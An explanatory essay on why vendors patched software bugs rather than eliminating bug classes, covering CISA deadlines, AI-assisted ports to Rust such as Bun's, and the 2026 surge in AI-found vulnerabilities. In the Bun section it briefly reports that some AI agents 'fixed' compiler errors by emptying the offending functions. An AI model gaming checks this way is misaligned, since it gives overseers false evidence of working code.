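| 2015 | Critical flaws on internet-facing systems | 30 days | The government's weekly scan report |
| 2019 | Critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems | 15 days for critical, 30 for high | CISA's first detection |
| 2021 | Flaws that attackers are known to have used | Two weeks, or six months if the CVE number dates from before 2021 | CISA lists the flaw |
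| 2026 | Flaws with a CVE number | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade | CISA lists the flaw as exploited, or the agency finds and records it |

Deadlines can speed up patching. CISA's 2019 directive, *BOD 19-02*, reports that after the 2015 rule, the number of critical flaws that agencies had left open for more than 30 days fell substantially. CISA did the scanning itself, so agencies couldn't improve their results by not looking for flaws. It also sent agency leaders scorecards showing the number of serious flaws. The scans, however, covered only what was visible from the internet.

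CISA's 2021 figures show that 42% of exploited flaws were first used by attackers on the day they became public, and half within two days. Even an agency that complied perfectly, patching every flaw in exactly two weeks, would have been exposed to at least half of these exploited flaws while attackers were using them.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines in CISA's current directive, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. CISA's acting director also urged other organisations to follow the approach, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

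Under the new directive, an agency gains nothing by overlooking a flaw that CISA has listed as exploited, because the countdown to the deadline starts anyway. For other flaws, the countdown starts when the agency finds them, so an agency that scans thoroughly has more deadlines to meet, and to miss, than one that scans badly. A separate directive governs scanning, which should limit how much an agency can gain by looking less.

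The deadlines give agencies some reason to buy safer software, since a product with few urgent flaws saves them a lot of hurried work. But the directive has no measure that would show the work saved.

Many organisations can't keep up with the patches they already have. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures quoted by the security company Tenable.

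### Measures that could show prevention

A company could report the number of new bugs per million lines of code, a measure that Android's engineers have used to compare programming languages. If the team of ten looks after 2 million lines, its rate falls from 50 per million each quarter to 20 once the fix is in place. Large and small products can be compared more fairly by this rate than by a plain count. But the rate still includes only the bugs someone has found, so a company that searches harder reports a higher rate. A team can also improve its rate by adding harmless code, or make it worse by deleting code that had no bugs.

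The share of one class among all bugs depends less on how hard a company looks for them. Injection flaws were 60 of the team's 100 reports. If the team had searched twice as hard for every kind of bug, it might have found 120 among 200, which is still 60%. After the class-level fix, the share is zero. But the share also falls when other bugs multiply. If there were 60 injection flaws among 240 bugs, the share would be only 25%, even though nobody had prevented any. Companies should therefore publish the number as well as the share. Both depend on accurate labels for each bug's type, which NIST no longer adds to every entry in its database.

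Neither figure helps a manager during the first two quarters, when the fix is unfinished and the results look bad. The team could instead use an automatic check, like the one Gaynor's team used, to count the queries that programmers still build by hand. If that number falls from 4,000 to 2,000 in the first quarter, the manager can see that the project is half done. But the count measures work completed, and the last few hundred queries may be the hardest to convert and the most exposed to attackers. No such count exists for missing permission checks.

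Vendors could also publish lists of the bug classes they have eliminated, with the products covered and the method used. Customers could compare these lists before they buy, and an outsider could disprove a claim by finding one SQL injection flaw in a product that supposedly can't have any. But vendors would choose what to include, so they could define a class narrowly or take credit for preventing SQL injection in a program that has no database. A careful vendor might publish nothing, because a flaw that disproved its claim would embarrass it more than another ordinary CVE.

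## Why was old code patched rather than rewritten, and has AI changed that?

Even companies that valued prevention had to deal with their existing code. Memory-safety bugs were the hardest case, because C and C++ allow them almost anywhere. To rule them out in an old program, a company has to replace the code, which may run to millions of lines. Dan Wallach, a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, said in IT Brew's *DARPA wants automation to cut costs of rewriting legacy C code* (2024) that some companies no longer want to maintain their C code but can't afford to pay a team to rewrite it.

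### What a rewrite costs besides typing

The standard warning against rewrites is Netscape. Its browser led the early web, but after version 4.0 the company decided to write the next one from scratch. In Joel on Software's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), the programmer Joel Spolsky called that decision "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". Netscape skipped version 5.0 and released the first public beta of 6.0 almost three years after 4.0. Its market share plummeted in the meantime.

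Spolsky's main argument is that old code looks messy because it contains years of small corrections. A function that only has to display a window may be two pages long. One line fixes a problem on computers without Internet Explorer, another handles low memory, and another handles a user removing a floppy disk too early. Each problem took weeks of real use to discover, and often the fix is recorded only in the code. A team that starts again loses those fixes. It also has to sell the old version for years, without the features customers are asking for.

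Other programs may also depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, dates from 1989, and the GIFLIB project asks people on its website not to redesign the library because so many applications use it.

Staff and tools have to change too. Microsoft's *Using Rust in Windows* (2019) reports that one engineer who tried Rust at the company liked the language but could not use its standard build tool inside Microsoft's own large build system. Rust's tests therefore could not run automatically alongside the others without further work. Thurrott's *Russinovich* lists developers' unfamiliarity with Rust among the remaining obstacles at Microsoft.

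Netscape is weaker evidence against rewrites than its reputation suggests. Microsoft was giving Internet Explorer away with Windows in the same years, so the rewrite can't explain all of Netscape's decline. Spolsky's article also describes Microsoft's failed attempt to rewrite Word from scratch, which did much less damage because Microsoft had kept developing the old version and still had a product to sell. The greatest danger in a rewrite seems to be stopping work on the old program.

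Spolsky also argued that programmers who start again will repeat most of the old mistakes. That is less true of memory-safety bugs if the new language rejects them. Spolsky advised tidying old code gradually. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, notes that Linux kernel developers do much the same, turning old code into new a piece at a time. Gradual tidying keeps past bug fixes, but it leaves C code in a language that still allows memory-safety bugs.

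### Cheaper protection for old code

Vendors also had options between patching and rewriting. The easiest was compiler hardening, in which the compiler adds safety checks to the program. One such check uses a stack canary, a secret number stored between a buffer and the address the program will jump to next. An overflow normally has to overwrite the number before it reaches the address, so the program checks the number before jumping and stops if it has changed. Because engineers only have to recompile, they can protect code that nobody at the company still understands. The checks slow the program slightly, and attackers have found ways around them.

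A sandbox is a restricted environment for a risky part of a program, such as the code that opens images. An attacker who takes over that part needs a second flaw to reach the user's files. To build one, engineers have to separate the risky part from the rest of the program, and passing data in and out of the sandbox slows the program down.

Safe wrappers, like Gaynor's SQLExecute function, put a dangerous operation inside code that handles it correctly. Many C++ programs use smart pointers, which release memory automatically when the program has finished with it. Smart pointers prevent many use-after-free bugs, but the compiler doesn't force anyone to use them.

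A vendor could add these protections one at a time and keep releasing new versions, whereas a full rewrite protects nobody until it is finished. The protections also worked against bugs that nobody had found yet, but when they stopped a break-in, the program often crashed instead.

### Bun's move to Rust in 11 days

Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. JavaScript manages memory automatically, and mixing the two approaches in Bun kept causing memory leaks, crashes and use-after-free bugs.

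*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun into Rust in May 2026. Although the code is public, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account because it bought Bun in December 2025, employs Sumner, and made the model the agents used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Bun's engineers had already tried most of the options that took less work than a rewrite. They ran their tests with a tool that detects memory errors and fed the program malformed input around the clock. On Windows they shipped a build with extra safety checks, but on macOS and Linux they used a faster one without bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing past the end of a list. They had also begun to add smart pointers, which Sumner thought were awkward to use and guaranteed nothing.

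Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it by hand, and could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time. Microsoft's experience suggests this is about right. Two of its developers ported Windows font-handling code to Rust in six months, producing 154,000 lines, according to The Stack. That is a year of work for one engineer, who would port about 178,000 lines in that time by Sumner's estimate.

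The agents worked in four stages:

1. **Planning.** Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. Agents then examined every data structure to work out how long each piece of memory had to last.
2. **Translation.** After a trial with three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each Rust file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
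3. **Compiling.** None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents worked through at once. Some agents "fixed" errors by emptying the functions that contained them, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.
4. **Testing.** The agents corrected failures until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

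The tests made more than a million checks on each of the three main operating systems. Bun's engineers had written them in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so they could check both the Zig and the Rust versions of Bun. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of the tests.

The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the manual port would have cost $900,000. The $165,000 leaves out Sumner's time and the clean-up afterwards, but the saving is still large. The time saved mattered at least as much, because a company can put off other work for 11 days far more easily than for a year. Sumner writes that without AI, the realistic alternative was to "do nothing and keep fixing the bugs" forever.

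By July the new version had fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. In a test that built the same small project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. The port also introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line ran an operation and checked that its result was right. Zig always ran the operation, but Rust's compiler removed the whole line from the released version, so the operation never happened.

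*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes another large port like Bun's, which produced 800,000 lines of Rust, and says that GitHub could not have afforded it before AI agents. GitHub sells Copilot, so it too was advertising its own product.

### Google's port of giflib

giflib is much smaller than Bun, with about 3,000 lines of C, but it handles images from strangers, which makes a memory-safety bug especially dangerous. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents its port as an example of how to replace C and C++ libraries with Rust. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, describes the steps.

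Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils gave the C code to Gemini, Google's AI model, and asked for Rust code that other programs could call exactly as they had called the C. Engineers had to correct some of the Rust by hand, especially where it exchanged data with C. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) stresses that such translations still need human oversight.

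The team then used differential testing, which gives the old and new programs the same input and compares the results. Both versions decoded more than 30 million real GIF files, and the images had to match bit for bit. Real files would include many of the odd cases that, as Spolsky warned, only old code handles. The team also ran 200 million tests with automatically generated input over six days.

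These tests uncovered two bugs in the original C. One was a mistake in an unusual case of decompression. The other, introduced by an earlier patch, let the program write outside its memory. Outside researchers later reported the memory bug, which became CVE-2026-26740. It did not affect Google's production systems because Google had already moved them to the Rust version.

The flaw may not have been very dangerous. *CVE-2026-26740*, from Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, says only that a remote attacker could use it for denial of service, which usually means crashing the program. But Debian also lists three of its releases as vulnerable, and each needs its own patch. 何 reports that the port also let Google remove the sandboxes it had been using for image decoding, which shortened the longest delays.

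### What can go wrong in a port

Both projects could check the new code against something reliable: Bun had its test suite, and Google had the old library and millions of images. Many old systems have few tests, and their owners no longer know exactly what the code is supposed to do. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen recommends that before translating anything, such owners separate the system into parts, learn what each part should do, make the code more uniform, write tests, and arrange to run the old and new versions side by side. AI can help with some of this, but van Deursen expects every step to need substantial investment.

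A port can also contain a lot of code that Rust's compiler doesn't fully check. Rust lets programmers mark a passage "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler can't verify, such as calling a C library. Kobzol (2026) explains in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that nearly all memory-safety bugs in Rust require such a passage. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were unsafe in July. Bun also still relies on large C and C++ components, including its JavaScript engine.

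One mistake that the AI reviewers caught in Bun shows the danger. The new code asked a C library to close a connection. The library still needed a piece of memory for a moment, but Rust released it immediately. The code compiled even though it would have caused a use-after-free bug.

Wolfgang Grieskamp, a former Google and Facebook engineer quoted in The Stack, thinks a direct translation to Rust will usually be either slow or full of unsafe code, because Rust programs need a different design from the start. But Bun's port was a close translation, and it is 2% to 5% faster than the old version on Sumner's benchmarks. Sumner expects to remove more of the unsafe code over time. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* points out that some unsafe code will often have to stay if C programs need to keep using the translated code.

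Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic either, such as forgetting to check that a visitor to an administrator's page is an administrator. By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in its software that year. Stenberg (2026) judges in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of them, or 17%. The share is much higher in some other programs. The think tank IFP, which proposes using AI to rewrite important open-source libraries in Rust, cites estimates of around 70% for C and C++ code.

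An AI-assisted search of Rust programs, published in August (Openwall, 2026), had confirmed 63 bugs by running code that triggered them. They included panics, in which Rust stops a program after detecting an error. A panic is much better than letting an attacker take control, but an attacker who can cause one at will can still shut down a service.

Even code without unsafe passages depends on other people's unsafe code. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory-safety bugs in Rust's own standard library, which almost every Rust program uses. Its AI scanning system found cases where a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger them. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces the bugs to unsafe code based on unwarranted assumptions that other code would not panic halfway through an operation, that programmers had written their own functions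 correctly, or that the underlying system could be trusted.

Bae had earlier worked on Rudra, a tool that looks for common mistakes in unsafe Rust. According to Georgia Tech, Rudra found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs in 43,000 Rust packages, or about one for every 160 packages. There were probably others it could not recognise. Still, reviewers have much less code to search in Rust's unsafe passages than in a C program, where almost any line that handles memory could be at fault.

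### A billion lines at Microsoft

DARPA's TRACTOR programme ("Translating All C to Rust") is more ambitious than Bun's port was. It aims to translate C automatically into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write (DARPA, *TRACTOR*). In 2025 DARPA awarded $5 million to a team from four universities to build tools that can also verify their translations, according to Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). MIT Lincoln Laboratory is evaluating the work. TRACTOR is still a research programme, and companies can't yet rely on it to convert all their old C code.

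In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, advertised a job with the goal of eliminating "every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030". His target was for one engineer to convert a million lines in a month. Four days later he explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI.

van Deursen puts Microsoft's C and C++ code at a billion lines. At the pace of the two developers who ported the font code, converting it would take about 6,500 engineer-years. At Bun's price of 31 cents a line, the AI would cost about $310 million. That is not out of reach for a company that spent more than $200 million on security training for its Windows staff after the 2002 memo. Bun's port also ran at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, faster than Hunt's target, only five months after Hunt set it. But Windows has to work with decades of other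 companies' programs and devices, so testing the result would be far harder than testing Bun.

For now, Microsoft is replacing the riskiest parts first. Besides the font code, it has ported to Rust a part of the Windows graphics system that had been a steady source of vulnerabilities. In *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*, Ciura wrote in September 2026 that Rust is now among the company's best-supported languages, but C++ "still dominates" and many systems will use both for years. Microsoft has also connected Rust to its own Windows compiler, making it easier to combine the two languages in one program. More than 100 of its code repositories use this connection.

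### How much does cost still explain?

The cost of a rewrite is a good explanation for why vendors kept large C and C++ programs for so long. Bun's engineers wanted to prevent memory bugs and knew about Rust, but they planned to stay with Zig until AI made a port affordable. But cost doesn't explain the SQL injection flaws that Gaynor's team removed in a week or two, or why vendors kept adding new C code to old programs. Android's engineers left most of their old code in place and cut memory-safety bugs by writing new code in a different language.

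AI makes it cheaper to fix a whole class of bugs, but also to patch individual ones. In the earlier invented example, a vendor could remove SQL injection for $10 million and would save $3 million in patches and support. Suppose $6 million of the $10 million goes to writing code and $4 million to testing and release.

| What AI makes 90% cheaper | Cost of the fix | Vendor's own saving | Vendor's gain |
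|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $3 million | −$7 million |
| Writing code | $4.6 million | $3 million | −$1.6 million |
| Writing, testing and release | $1 million | $3 million | +$2 million |
| All of these, and patching and support | $1 million | $0.3 million | −$0.7 million |

If AI speeds up only the writing of new code, the vendor will still choose to patch. If testing also becomes cheap, a rewrite saves the vendor more than it costs, even if the vendor isn't liable for its users' losses. If patches become cheap too, the vendor is again better off patching, although its users still bear their $40 million in losses. If AI finds many more bugs, that favors rewriting, because the vendor has more patches to write.

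A project can also have good reasons to refuse a cheap rewrite. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders published two AI-written copies of curl in Rust, one of which reportedly cost $8,600. Stenberg calculated that curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs during the little over three weeks that agents spent converting the code for that copy. The copy had none of those fixes, and someone would have to keep adding new ones. Stenberg thinks curl's users depend more on its maintainers than on its language. One reader replied that C's dangers may also have kept developers from attempting useful changes, which Stenberg denied.

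Bun avoided this problem because its own team made the port and then maintained only the Rust version. Other vendors that have good tests and engineers who can supervise the agents can no longer assume that a port will take years. Rewriting an old tax or payments system with few tests still costs most of what it did before AI.

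## Can fixing bugs one at a time ever make a product safe?

Vendors could have made stable products safe by patching bugs one at a time, without rewriting anything, if programs had few enough vulnerabilities for vendors to find nearly all of them. Patching would not then have been the worse choice, as it is under all the explanations so far.

### A million bugs

In the 2001 article that compared the banks, Ross Anderson also calculated whether a defender could ever win by fixing bugs one at a time. He assumed that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester would take a billion hours on average to find any particular one. In his example, Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million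 hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs to find, testers discover one for every 1,000 hours of work. Paddy therefore finds one bug a year, and Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total. Anderson printed 100,000 and 10%, both ten times too high for those inputs. The correct figures strengthen the argument, because they lower the chance that Brian already knows about Paddy's bug from 10% to 1%.

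If Brian fixes every bug he finds and nobody adds new ones, the share left after *t* years is `e^(−0.01t)`:

| Years of patching | Bugs left | Bugs Paddy finds per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 905,000 | 0.9 |
| 69 | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| 230 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

Fixing a whole class of bugs at once could remove as many as Brian would in 69 years of work. Anderson suggested that if half the bugs were stack overflows, a common kind of buffer overflow, a new compiler might remove them all. Paddy would still find a bug every two years, so Brian would need similar fixes for other classes too.

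Anderson also considered the possibility that only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need about 100 helpers, but Brian would still find only 1% of the dangerous bugs each year. The vendor could instead make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but Anderson thought this was unlikely because it would make applications harder to write.

The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. If some are easier, Paddy and Brian will both tend to find those first, so Brian will have fixed more of Paddy's bugs than the table suggests. Ozment (2005) used records of rediscovered flaws to dispute the view that two people seldom find the same one. By contrast, Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* describes research on a stockpile of secret flaws. Outsiders had found only about 5.7% of them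 after a year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

### Did finding bugs reduce the supply?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented in 2004, asked whether all the work of finding and publishing vulnerabilities did any measurable good. It starts with a researcher who discovers a flaw that nobody else seems to know about. If the researcher publishes it, along with a patch, attackers will use it against customers who haven't installed the patch. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless a criminal finds the flaw too. In that case customers suffer secret attacks first and public ones later. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if

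```
chance of rediscovery × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm
```

If the public attacks would cost $10 million and the secret ones $2 million, publishing a flaw is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 10/12, or 83%. It can be that high only if people will eventually find most of the flaws in the program. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, the chance is close to zero, and publishing mostly helps attackers.

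Rescorla tested this with ICAT, the forerunner of the US National Vulnerability Database. Cleaning the data left 1,391 of the 1,678 vulnerabilities recorded for the programs in the study. Rescorla looked more closely at four systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. The rate of discovery did not clearly fall in any of them as they aged. When flaws were grouped by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even an analysis that exaggerated the decline gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, meaning half the flaws would still be there after that time.

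These results don't prove that the supply stayed constant. FreeBSD had only 39 recorded flaws, so a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed, and Rescorla had no measure of how hard people were searching. The conclusion was also narrower than the title suggests. Rescorla doubted the value of publishing more examples of known classes of vulnerability, which make up much of the CVE list, but thought that research into new classes and into defences might well be worthwhile.

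### OpenBSD's slow improvement

Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, found a decline. They argued that ICAT's entries often left out older versions of a program that had the same flaw, which made old flaws look new. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first, and traced each flaw through the history of the source code to find when it was introduced.

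Ozment and Schechter counted 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years from May 1998. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The average gap between reports grew from about 20 days to 42. They estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

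That amounts to removing about 14% of the remaining flaws each year, compared with Brian's 1%. Patching can therefore make a program safer, though even in OpenBSD half of the old flaws reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD was also a favourable case, because its developers had done a large security audit before the study began and 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first. New and altered code introduced another 53 of the reported flaws.

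A decline in reports can also mean that people have stopped looking. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities and found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, but the trend they found lasted. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

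In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computing that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. Rice's theorem, a result in that theory, shows that no general method can decide every interesting question about what any given program will do, so no tool can list all the vulnerabilities in all programs. Spring recommends distributing patches quickly and designing systems that can withstand attacks.

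The theorem is less of an obstacle to eliminating particular classes of bug. The compiler of a memory-safe language can reject any program it can't show to be safe, including some harmless ones, so it doesn't have to decide whether every possible program is safe. The theorem also doesn't show how many vulnerabilities a particular program has, or how long an attacker would need to find the next one.

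### The surge of 2026

AI has since given defenders far more power to search for bugs than Brian had. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects access to the model so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs published since January. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares this with a separate count by CVE.ICU, which stood at 97,664 the next morning and 48,150 for all of 2025. Both 2026 counts exceed a mid-year forecast of around 66,000 for the full year, cited in Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026).

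A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the rise to people searching with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes: organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, more projects publish advisories on GitHub, and many open-source programs are getting sustained attention for the first time. Glasswing accounts for little of the public total. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's entries. That count leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners found and fixed privately in their own products.

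Large vendors published record numbers of fixes. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update and 974 in September. *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Oracle's July update had 1,449 fixes, up from 309 a year earlier, and that one update to Google's Chrome browser had 433, up from 11. Google had found 401 of the 433 itself, presumably before most attackers could.

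Many of the new entries are minor, and Trend Micro notes that the share rated critical has roughly halved. But the number of serious flaws in well-known products has also risen. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

It is less clear how much attackers have gained:

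- **The US catalogue of exploited flaws** showed no rise by late July, according to Claims Journal.
- **Google's researchers** counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports their figures, which work out at about two-thirds more per month.
- **VulnCheck** puts the exploited share at a steady 1.4% or so. With twice as many CVEs, that would mean about twice as many exploited flaws.

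These counts cover different flaws and periods. Together they suggest that attacks have increased, but probably no faster than discoveries.

### Finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them

Checking and fixing bugs is now the slowest step. Anthropic's dashboard for open-source software listed 37,966 findings on 2 November, but its public ledger marked only 217 of them as fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity argues that Anthropic is burdening volunteers with unhelpful reports. For example, curl's developers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

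However, nobody outside Anthropic had yet reviewed most of the 37,966 candidates. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), external reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. The public ledger marked 5,087 findings as disclosed, so the fairest comparison is 217 fixes out of 5,087, or about 4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism holds and some rests on a misreading. By the end of November, confirmed patches had risen to 629, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

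Microsoft has far more engineers than any volunteer project, and it had trouble keeping up too. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes a recording of an internal meeting in mid-May. In April, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. Microsoft planned to fix the critical bugs first, start on the important ones in August, and then fix about 300 moderate ones. The internal documents didn't mention minor bugs. Managers treated 31 May as the day when the rest of the world would have similar tools.

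Fixing the worst bugs first is normal and usually sensible, but an attacker may be able to combine several lesser ones. For example, one bug might reveal where a program keeps its data, while another lets the attacker change that data. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic, told ProPublica that a chain of four low-level flaws can be as dangerous as one serious flaw, so Microsoft may be underestimating the risk. Microsoft replied that its assessments have long taken chains into account. It declined to say how many bugs it had fixed since the meeting.

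Fixing minor bugs is also more worthwhile when attackers can chain them. There are about 331 million ways to choose four bugs from 300, though hardly any of those sets would make a working attack. If Microsoft fixed half of the 300, about 20 million sets would remain, or 6%. Fixing a whole class of bugs would break every chain that needs a bug from that class, and nobody would have to work out in advance which bugs combine.

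### When patches cause the damage

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report that linked the outages to hurried patching. Several outages close together don't prove a common cause, but more patches could mean more failures. If one patch in 250 breaks something, 118 patches a month, Microsoft's total in May, would cause a failure about every two months. September's 974 patches would cause about four in one month.

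Customers can reduce this risk by testing each patch before installing it, but that gives attackers more time. Recorded Future, a security company, told Bloomberg that the average time attackers needed to exploit a vulnerability had dropped from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to turn patches into working attacks more quickly. A customer who tests a patch for a week may therefore be attacked before installing it, but installing every patch immediately may shut down the customer's own systems. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with the patches.

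Pressure to fix bugs quickly may grow, because Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for its high- and critical-severity findings from January 2027. That is a third of the time Google's Project Zero has traditionally allowed.

AI weakens one of Rescorla's arguments against publishing flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, told developers in *Linux 7.1-rc4* (2026) that if they had found a bug with AI, somebody else had probably found it too. Keeping such a flaw secret protects customers less than it used to, because criminals are more likely to find it themselves.

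### Is AI draining the supply?

In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), published in August after the Black Hat security conference, Tony Anscombe suggests that AI might eventually finish checking all the software written over the past 30 years, which humans could never have done. Developers could use the same tools to remove flaws from new programs before release. The number of discoveries would peak and then fall to very few. Anscombe admits that this may be misplaced optimism.

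Anderson's example shows what would have to happen. Suppose AI makes both Paddy and Brian 100 times faster, and Brian's fixes reach every computer immediately. The table shows how many bugs Paddy finds before Brian does, first with a program that never changes and then with one that gains 100,000 new bugs a year:

| Year | No AI, no new bugs | AI, no new bugs | AI, 100,000 new bugs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
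| 1 | 1 | 63 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 23 | 31 |
| 6 | 1 | fewer than 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | almost none | 10 |

If the program never changes, Paddy eventually gets to about 100 bugs first, with or without AI. With AI, nearly all of these come in the first five years instead of over centuries, so those years are very dangerous but the program is much safer afterwards. If new bugs keep arriving, Paddy's finds level off at ten a year with AI, ten times as many as before. In reality, fixes take time to write and install, which would make the results in both AI columns worse.

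Linux offers some evidence for each view. In April, Torvalds suspected in *Linux 7.0* (2026) that AI tools would keep finding unusual cases "for a while". In November he was more hopeful, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The lead developer of BPF, the part of Linux that runs small sandboxed programs inside the kernel, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, and said the tide "may" be starting to turn. Even when fixes outpace reports, the backlog can shrink while many bugs remain undiscovered.

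The same announcement covered a large test version of Linux, which followed the largest first test version in the kernel's history, so developers were still adding a great deal of code. Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviews other developers' changes, was cutting back on reviews because AI-generated work had grown to about half of what he saw, and fewer careful reviews could let more bugs into the new code. AI-assisted ports like Bun's also replace old, well-tested code with new code, although porting to Rust rules out many of the most dangerous mistakes.

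An experiment at Arizona State University suggests that the kernel still had many undiscovered flaws in the summer. Yan Shoshitaishvili and a group of undergraduates found around 300 flaws in it with older GPT models. They improved the way the models worked through the code and found about 600. After training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, they found about 1,000, more than they could properly report. The totals rose because the search improved, so they partly measure the search method. The gain from training on known vulnerabilities also suggests that many of the undiscovered flaws resembled earlier ones.

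### How to tell

The total number of CVEs can't show whether AI is leaving fewer serious flaws to find, because it mixes old code with new and careful searches with casual ones. A better test would date each flaw by when it entered the code, as Ozment and Schechter did, and keep the amount of searching fixed. Researchers could run the same model with the same budget every few months on a version of a program that is unchanged except for bug fixes. If serious flaws are running out, each run should find fewer of them, and a new, stronger model should also find few. If the stronger model finds hundreds more, the earlier decline showed only the limits of the old model.

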